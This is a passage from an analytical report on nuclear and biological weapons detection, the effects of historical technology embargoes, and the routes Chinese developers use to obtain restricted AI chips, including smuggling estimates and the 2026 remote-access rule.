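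Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This is good evidence that the strikes set back enrichment at known sites. It provides little evidence about other sites, which matter because Iraq's decisive work after 1981 took place in new buildings.

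### How the secrets came out

| Source | Case | Years since the work began | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 6 | The Soviet Union was probably working on anthrax weapons |
| Defector | Pasechnik, 1989 | 16 | The size of the Soviet programme |
| Defector | Iraqi engineer, 1991 | 10 | Iraq's calutrons |
| Defector | Hussein Kamel, 1995 | 5 | The crash programme to build one bomb |
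| Exiles, perhaps briefed by spies | Natanz, 2002 | 17 | Iran's enrichment programme |
| Procurement trail | Growth medium in Iraq, 1995 | About 10 | Iraq's biological weapons |
| Imagery and other intelligence | Fordow, 2009 | About 3 | A second Iranian enrichment plant |
| Inspection | Documents in Baghdad, 1991 | 10 | Iraq's work on bomb design |

People who knew the secret were responsible for at least three of these eight exposures, and probably more. But they came forward late. Biopreparat had employed thousands of people for sixteen years before a senior employee defected to the West. Defectors and inspectors were also most effective together. The engineer's account of the calutrons would have remained a rumour if inspectors had not been in Iraq with the right to chase the trucks.

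Satellite images show activity at a site, but often not its purpose. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The vehicles could have been moving uranium or clearing rubble, and the agency had to ask Iran for a visit to find out.

It also matters which part of the work is hard to hide. Allison and Herzog point out that engineers can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, whereas making the material for it usually takes large plants or gives off detectable traces. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material. Biological weapons have no comparable bottleneck, since a small vial can seed a large batch and the equipment is common. This probably helps explain why the largest of the three programmes was the one that satellites and export records revealed least about. (The corresponding bottleneck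 in AI is large stocks of chips.)

### Programmes that nobody found

A table of exposed weapons programmes leaves out any that are still secret. If a state has hidden one for forty years, the table's average time to detection understates how long programmes stay hidden. Allison and Herzog say that inspectors and spies kept the odds of undetected nuclear proliferation low for most of the period after the Cold War. They may well be right, but the known cases alone can't establish it.

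Programmes that came to light for reasons unrelated to detection offer a partial check. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed them only in March 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but they didn't know how many bombs South Africa had. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier without telling the IAEA. Outsiders tend to suspect large programmes even when they can't tell how large they are, and can miss small experiments altogether.

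Published dates can create a bias in the other direction, making detection look slower than it was, because intelligence services often hide what they know to protect their sources. For example, the public learned about Fordow years after Western agencies did.

### Why suspicion can outlast the weapons

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it did much of this in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that nothing was left. It had lied about so much until 1995 that other governments took missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in the four months to March 2003 without finding an active programme, but the United States still invaded.

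Clean inspections persuade few people, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a country has a hidden programme, and thinks inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, the government should still be 67% sure (0.4 divided by 0.6). If it thinks the programme is hidden so well that inspectors have only a 20% chance, a clean report should lower its confidence only to 76%. Many independent searches would lower it much further, but a government that suspects one clever hiding place will not treat the searches as independent.

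The Soviet Union made the same mistake about the United States. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek recalled in his memoir that he and his colleagues assumed this was a lie. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found some of them derelict. The Americans had kept to the ban, but without inspections their compliance did not reassure Alibek and his colleagues.

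A state that disarms but isn't believed gives up its weapons and is still punished for cheating. Even apart from this, Saddam had little incentive to comply. The Security Council had promised to lift its embargo on Iraqi oil once he disarmed, but American officials made clear that they wanted sanctions to stay as long as he ruled. He also told his American interrogators that he had feared Iran more than the United States and had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about whether he had disarmed.

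Inspections can give a country's adversaries useful intelligence. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said in November that the IAEA probably wanted to see the bombed sites to judge how well American weapons had worked. He offered no evidence, but Iraq made a similar complaint in the 1990s with some justification, because American intelligence had used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Iran can also point out that it kept to the main limits of the 2015 deal until after the United States had left it. Its critics answer that it invited suspicion by never giving an honest account of the work it did before 2003. Both points are correct, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

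Suspicion sometimes fades, as it did with South Africa. The country invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time and gave them its production records, and the IAEA found no sign that it had kept anything back. But South Africa had disarmed by choice, and the incoming government did not want a bomb.

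## What did earlier technology embargoes do to the industries they targeted?

Iraq and Iran relied on foreign suppliers for much of their secret weapons work, and governments use technology embargoes to cut off such suppliers. An embargo also holds back the target country's civilian firms by denying them foreign machines and parts, though it gives them customers who would otherwise buy from foreign competitors.

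### Why an embargo can work like a tariff

Tariffs make foreign products more expensive and embargoes make them scarce, so in both cases local producers make more and learn by doing so. The Napoleonic Wars offer a rare chance to measure this effect. Napoleon tried to close Europe to British goods from 1806, but smugglers kept some routes open, so spinners in some French regions faced much less British competition than those in others. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) found that the better-protected regions of the French Empire added more mechanised cotton spinning. They still had more of it long afterwards, and their industry produced more value per head until the second half of the nineteenth century.

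Juhász cautioned in an article by the American Economic Association (2017) that such protection really only works for countries behind the technological frontier, whose firms still have know-how to acquire. Napoleon's blockade also differed from an embargo because it kept out goods that French firms could already make. Those who impose an embargo pick the goods that the target finds hardest to make, and often withhold the machines for making them too.

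A large home market reduces the harm from an embargo, but doesn't replace foreign know-how. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) models a world that splits into two trading blocs, with India in the Eastern one. Because India buys mostly from its own producers, it loses only 1–2% of its welfare when the model leaves out the spread of ideas. The loss rises to 7–10% when the model also lets firms learn from the foreign inputs they use.

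Leaks of machines and materials can help local producers, as they may have done in Rhodesia, but smuggled finished goods take their customers.

### The Soviet copies of IBM

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It lasted until 1994. Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, according to the CIA, but Soviet industry could not match the West in quantity or quality. The embargo was partial. Time reported that Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, bought two American Univac computers in 1975 for about $5 million each, although Washington blocked the sale of a more advanced $13 million machine.

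In the late 1960s the Soviet government and its allies decided to copy the IBM 360, a family of general-purpose computers launched in 1964. Their version, the Ryad series, used the same instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out, so that it could run IBM's software. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that the designers learned more from IBM's technical documents, both published and confidential, than from the IBM machines they obtained. An embargo on hardware does little to stop that kind of copying. An East German Ryad model ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on one of the Soviet models.

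Production was a bigger problem than design. The Soviet bloc made only 10–15% of the Ryad computers it had planned for 1971–75, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that both generations of Ryad reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied, and that poorer quality and smaller numbers put the bloc about four years further behind. Across all types of computer equipment, the American lead ranged from three years to more than ten. In the 1970s, *Time* had given a similar range of three to ten years. The Soviet industry was advancing quickly, but the West was too, and the gap did not close.

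The reasons the CIA listed in 1985 for the Soviet lag were all domestic, such as production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, secrecy that kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and officials who feared that computers would weaken their control of information. Scale also mattered. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said that high volume had taught them which production steps caused defects, and Soviet factories had far fewer chips to learn from.

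Even legal access to foreign technology sometimes achieved little. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that the company stopped making that same year. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were not good enough. Even so, the CIA thought more factories or production know-how from abroad could close particular gaps, at least for a time. CoCom probably lengthened a lag that the Soviet economy would have had anyway, but nobody can say by how many years.

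The Soviet Union also obtained forbidden technology through theft and false paperwork. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* (1982) describes a "massive, well planned" national programme to acquire it. In the best-known case, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed in April 1981 to sell a Soviet trade organisation four milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case*, the machines were two storeys high and could shape submarine propellers smoothly enough to make them quieter. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The machines were declared to the Japanese trade ministry as a simpler model that CoCom allowed.

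After the sale became public in 1987, Tech Monitor cited an estimate that new sensors to detect the quieter submarines would cost the United States $1 billion, over fifty times the price of the machines. How much the machines helped quiet the submarines is uncertain. Toshiba claimed in September 1987 that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the same purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba had a reason to spread the blame, but a Norwegian report the next month also named companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain as suspects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. All those countries except West Germany had ignored Norway's requests for help.

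### India's supercomputer and its rocket engine

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy a Cray supercomputer for scientific research. The United States refused to sell the model India wanted, fearing that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and later sold India a weaker one for weather forecasting. In the late 1980s India's government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build its own supercomputer. A prototype came second to an American machine among those tested at a show in Zurich in 1990, and the centre completed the machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

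India managed this quickly because it didn't have to make the processors. The PARAM 8000 linked many transputers, British chips that were designed to work together and that anyone could buy. The refusal therefore led Indian engineers to learn how to build parallel computers, but it did not give India a chip industry. In November 2025 India's fastest supercomputer ranked 188th in the world, and its main processors came from Nvidia.

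India had a much longer wait for a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and can lift heavy satellites into high orbits. In January 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy two such engines from the Soviet space company Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more. The United States said the deal broke international limits on the spread of missile technology, and in May 1992 it put sanctions on both organisations. Critics replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because they take so long to fuel. In 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology and supply more finished engines instead.

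India started its own engine project in 1994, building on some small-scale research. The first Indian engine failed in flight in April 2010, and India did not succeed until January 2014, almost 20 years after the project began. India flew its new rocket with Russian engines from 2001, so not all of that time was lost, but those engines may also have made the Indian project less urgent. With Russian help, Indian engineers would very likely have mastered the engine before 2014, though it is impossible to know how much sooner. The long effort left India able to design cryogenic engines by itself, and a larger Indian engine helped send its spacecraft to the Moon in 2023.

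### Satellites without American parts

American satellite controls mostly helped European companies. In October 1998, after American firms had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress passed a law that, starting in March 1999, put commercial satellites and their components under the same export rules as weapons. European companies then needed American permission to launch a satellite on a Chinese rocket if it contained even one American part. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, replaced its American parts and advertised satellites free of them. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites, starting in 2005.

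The American satellite industry's share of world satellite manufacturing fell from roughly 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the following decade, according to its own figures. Export controls were probably not the only reason, since the telecoms market crashed in 2001 and European manufacturers were already strong. Exporters had complained about such losses before. *Export Controls*, an American critique of the CoCom system, cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year.

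The European satellites depended more on American technology than their makers claimed. American investigators found that some contained American electronics that the supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified as uncontrolled. Aeroflex agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million, and Thales Alenia Space dropped the product line. By then Congress had allowed the government to relax the rules for most countries, but not for China.

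### A ban on Intel chips and the world's fastest computer

In February 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to four Chinese suppercomputing centres because it believed China used their computers for nuclear weapons work. One of those computers, Tianhe-2, was then the fastest in the world. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used only Chinese-designed processors and ran almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test.

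The ban didn't start the TaihuLight project, although people often cite the supercomputer as proof that the ban backfired. TaihuLight's processors had been in development since the mid-2000s, and an earlier version had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. Sixteen months is too little time to design a processor and build a machine with 40,960 of them. The ban may, however, have brought the project more money or attention.

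Tianhe-2 is a better guide to what the ban did. Its operators had planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips in 2015, but they had to wait for a Chinese replacement, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings only in 2018. The ban therefore delayed the upgrade by two or three years, after which China had a second domestic supercomputer processor. Despite its speed record, TaihuLight was slower than the old Tianhe-2 on a test that depends more on moving data to and from memory.

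### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned exports of electronics and machine tools that Russian arms factories need. They later put 50 types of goods on a common high-priority list. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so economists add up what other countries report selling to it.

Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half and had not recovered, although its arms industry needed more of them than before. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. They work for the KSE Institute in Kyiv, which wants stricter controls, but their data also show the limits of existing controls.

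Russia's success in finding replacements depended on the product:

| Goods | What happened after 2022 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Hong Kong became the main supplier, but sent less than the Netherlands alone had sold before |
| Bearings, optical parts and similar components | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced much of the Western supply, and imports probably fell little |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose, with China replacing Western makers |

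The Dutch figures also show stockpiling. Russian imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million per month earlier in 2021 to $63 million in December, according to an earlier edition of the tracker (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026).

Other customs studies also found that trade shifted from the EU to other suppliers. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) found that direct EU exports of the banned goods fell sharply and immediately, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea sold Russia more. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) found that the bans cost French exporters little overall, though a few firms and industries bore most of the loss.

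Much of this replacement trade comes from producers outside the countries that imposed the controls, so it isn't smuggling. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026) estimates that these producers now supply 67% of Russia's imports of high-priority goods, up from 55% in 2023. About 16% of the imports are made inside the sanctioning countries and resold through intermediaries, and about 13% are made elsewhere by those countries' companies. Stopping all the smuggling would therefore still leave Russia with two-thirds of its supply.

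Sources disagree on the size of the overall fall. A paper by the think tank Bruegel, summarised in FREE Policy Briefs' *Export Controls*, found that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" were back near their pre-invasion level in 2023. Risinger and colleagues admit that their method undercounts evasion, because trading partners have reason to hide sales and some, including the United Arab Emirates, publish no detailed figures. The true fall is probably smaller than the tracker's figures suggest. But more recent data show no surge. China sold Russia $1.9 billion of high-priority goods in the first half of 2025, about 7% less than a year earlier, according to SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*.

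Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russian buyers paid roughly four times as much as China's other customers in 2025 for goods in the same categories, a premium of about 300%. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, and some of the difference may reflect better products, but the premium grew as Russia came to depend on China. Across all its suppliers, Russia has paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war, partly because it buys wireless equipment at a discount. These averages are sensitive to how economists treat outliers and whether they weight goods by quantity or value.

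The sanctioning countries could still close some routes. Russian imports of one group of electronics from India rose from at most $10 million in a typical month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September, after the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks in July that it could punish them for handling such trade. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) reports that imports without the trademark owner's consent, which Russia legalised in 2022, also fell, by 45% to $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025. But that is weak evidence about chips, because the fall was partly due to officials removing cosmetics from the list of permitted goods.

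Under the embargo, Russia has so far found new suppliers but has not developed an advanced chip industry. Russian companies had designed their own processors for years, including a line called Elbrus that goes back to a Soviet project of the 1970s. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the modern versions until 2022, and no Russian factory could make them.

### Time lost and capability gained

| Case | Domestic work before the embargo | Time lost | Capability gained |
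|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Yes, but only just before CoCom began | Mainframes 7–8 years behind, largely for domestic reasons | A large industry making copies |
| Indian supercomputer | Very little | About four years | Parallel computers using foreign chips |
| Indian rocket engine | Small-scale research | Perhaps a decade or more, eased by Russian engines | Independent engine design |
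| Satellites for China | Yes, in Europe | A few years | European satellites with fewer American parts |
| Chinese supercomputers | Yes, about ten years | Two or three years for one machine | Two families of processors |
| Russian electronics | Yes, but Taiwan made the chips | More than four years so far for advanced chips | New suppliers, little new production |

The quickest apparent successes, TaihuLight and the European satellites, came from industries that already had most of what they needed. Judging the embargo by the time between the ban and the new product therefore greatly exaggerates how much it spurred development. The same mistake is easy to make with China's AI chips, which were also in development before 2022. Where engineers had to start almost from nothing, as with India's rocket engine, the delay was long, but the skill they gained was more clearly a result of the embargo.

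Famous cases may also make embargoes seem to backfire more often than they do, because a record-breaking computer makes headlines and a factory that never opened for lack of machines is unlikely to. On the other hand, "time lost" assumes that the target would have used the time well if it had been able to buy freely. India might have kept buying foreign supercomputers and never learned to build one. In that case, the refusal to sell delayed its scientists' work but helped its computer industry develop sooner.

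## How do Chinese developers get restricted computing power?

When the US government cut off Intel's processors in 2015, Chinese supercomputer builders could use their own designs instead. But Chinese AI developers had nothing to match Nvidia's best chips when US export controls began in October 2022, and many have continued to rely on American technology, which they get through five channels.

| Channel | Was it lawful at the time? |
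|---|---|
| Chips designed to fall under the thresholds | Yes, until the United States changed the rules |
| Processor parts that TSMC made for Huawei through intermediaries | No, for anyone who hid the real buyer |
| Smuggled chips | No under American law, though Chinese law allows their sale |
| Rented compute and subsidiaries abroad | Apparently yes until November 2026, but the US government now disputes part of this |
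| Distillation, or copying a model's abilities from its outputs | Usually a breach of the model owner's terms of use, but not of the chip controls |

### Chips designed for the thresholds

Nvidia announced the A800, its first chip designed to comply with the new rules, a month after they came out. It was an A100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, with its connection to other chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 of 2023 was an H100 with its connection slowed in the same way, but it kept its full speed on 8-bit numbers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. American law allowed sales of both chips to China until late 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict.

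Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a notification. It has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but faster memory, so it runs trained models better than one would expect from its score. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100e, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence. The US government lifted that restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then limited purchases.

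Since January 2026, Nvidia has also been able to apply for licences to sell more powerful chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers. Another requires the recipient to screen its own customers so that unauthorised users can't access the chips remotely.

### Huawei's orders from TSMC

Huawei reportedly obtained about 2 million chip dies from TSMC through shell companies, enough for about a million of its 910C processors, which use two each. Since 2020, foreign factories that use American technology have needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. TSMC has said that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. If the reports are right, the shell companies broke the rule by hiding who the chips were for.

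The United States responded by putting more of the burden on chip factories. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), a factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, for example because an approved company designed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the government narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption.

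### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's compute. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes rented chips. It also excludes Huawei's dies, because all the smuggling cases it draws on involve Nvidia hardware.

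The researchers built two models and combined the results. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each unknown quantity a range, repeatedly draws random values from those ranges, and measures the spread of answers.

The diversion model starts from chips alleged to be diverted or missing. Epoch AI counted about 157,000 of these in court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, equal to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100e total. One is an American prosecution over servers made by Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer (about 141,000 H100e), and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (about 111,000 H100e). The remaining cases range from six chips, in a case involving a college student, to 10,000.

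Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes a range of zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed, and between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion for Super Micro. Next, it raises the total to account for unexposed cases. It assumes that known cases represent about 25% of the real volume, with a 90% interval of 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. This assumption is based partly on estimated detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that this kind of smuggling is easier to detect than most illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

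Simple division shows how much depends on that one assumption. The figures below are plain arithmetic, not Epoch AI's model:

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total, if every allegation is true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e |

The model's median is about 530,000 H100e, less than half of the middle row, because the model discounts the allegations first. A rough reconstruction gets close to that figure. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of Megaspeed's and all the rest gives about 190,000. Subtracting 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000.

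The resale model estimates smuggling from sales within China, where journalists have interviewed chip sellers. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give around 120,000 chips, but a few very large sellers would raise the total well above that. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

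The two models estimate the same quantity and roughly agree, which is some reassurance, but they use some of the same evidence. Several cases appear in both, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China came from the alleged Super Micro scheme. Averaging the models narrows the final interval, probably too much if both rely on the same reporting.

Two earlier estimates gave somewhat lower figures. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, for the think tank CNAS, estimated that 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, built on their work to cover 2025.

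| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure as its starting point | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Most of the gap comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers sold more H100s than older A100s in 2024, and that about half of the smuggled chips in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation. The mix affects the totals because 400 A100s equal only 126 H100e, while one Blackwell equals more than two. The three estimates are much less independent than they look, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale model.

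### What have prosecutors charged, and what have they proved?

Courts have tested very little of the alleged total of 282,000 H100e. In one case that ended in a conviction, the owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case, well under 1% of the alleged total. The plea agreement treats those chips as having reached China.

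In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to Chinese customers through a company in South-East Asia. The co-founder pleaded not guilty and no longer works at Super Micro. The company isn't a defendant and has promised to cooperate, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. According to the indictment, servers worth $2.5 billion went to the South-East Asian company. Prosecutors allege that most of them reached China, but give a definite figure for only $510 million worth.

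Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The suspicion rests largely on Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's records showed about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The difference of 50,000 could include chips in storage or in transit, as well as smuggled ones. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and checked the company's premises with Singaporean police in June 2025, the month Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Yet the New York Times found from shipping records that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the next eight months (*Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, carried by the Business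 Times).

In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim in the rule that any had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, objected that the listing would have little effect because it left out the provision covering chips made abroad. New licence rules for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand took effect the same month and probably cover much of that gap.

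In Taiwan, prosecutors in the port of Keelung charged nine people in August 2026, including a manager at Nvidia and employees of Super Micro. They allege that the group smuggled 74 servers to China and tried to send another 56, which the coast guard seized in May. The charges are forgery and breach of trust, because Taiwan has been prosecuting suspected smugglers under other local laws while it prepares to align its rules with American ones. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia told Taiwanese officials it disagreed with the charges, and that its own inquiry found no sign that the manager knew of any diversion. If each of the 74 servers held the usual eight chips, the group moved about 600 chips, or some 1,350 H100e. Reaching Epoch AI's central estimate would take nearly 500 operations of that size, so either there are many small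 networks or a few large ones account for most of the trade.

Evidence from Chinese buyers is more direct but covers tiny quantities. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found in Chinese government procurement documents that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so its totals are almost certainly too low. The records show that institutions with military links can get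 restricted chips, but not how many chips enter China overall.

### How Nvidia's answer changed

For a long time Nvidia denied there was a problem. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025, adding that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and won't fit in a backpack. But the Taiwanese indictment quotes a message in which one defendant asks for a forklift, according to the New York Times.

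On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained Nvidia had complied with the law. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a long supply chain and said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Senators also pressed him on his personal relationship with Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, who is not related to him.

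In the more carefully worded *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That would be true even if many customers did divert chips, as long as Nvidia didn't suspect them. By the New York Times' count, about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance. American prosecutors have sent the company subpoenas as a witness, not a suspect.

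### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips by sending its data and code to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and getting back a trained model, without ever taking delivery of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity this way was not subject to export controls, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 rule banned the shipment of chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't make clear whether that covered rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centres spread quickly through South-East Asia, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

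Chinese developers can also get chips through overseas subsidiaries. A CBS investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some then leased or sold them to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States generally isn't an export, so the first purchase may be lawful even when the resale abroad needs a licence. A Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba was blacklisted alongside Megaspeed. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and denied ever redirecting restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

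The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed to close these routes with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide compute above a certain threshold to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. The H100 figure is little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3, so the rule covers far more than the largest training runs.

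Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The licence requirement also applies when a data centre that already has its chips takes on Chinese customers above the limit. A supplier must assume a violation if a foreign data centre won't provide enough information about its customers. Systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops do, are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

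The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

The Bureau now claims that some rentals already needed a licence under the 2023 rule, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable, and data centres that relied on the old advice have good reason to complain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Bureau has the power to regulate compute rentals at all. The Bureau had itself backed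 the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it more authority over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to respond, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. No published estimate shows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is too early to say how much of it the rule will cut off.

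### Copying a model from its answers

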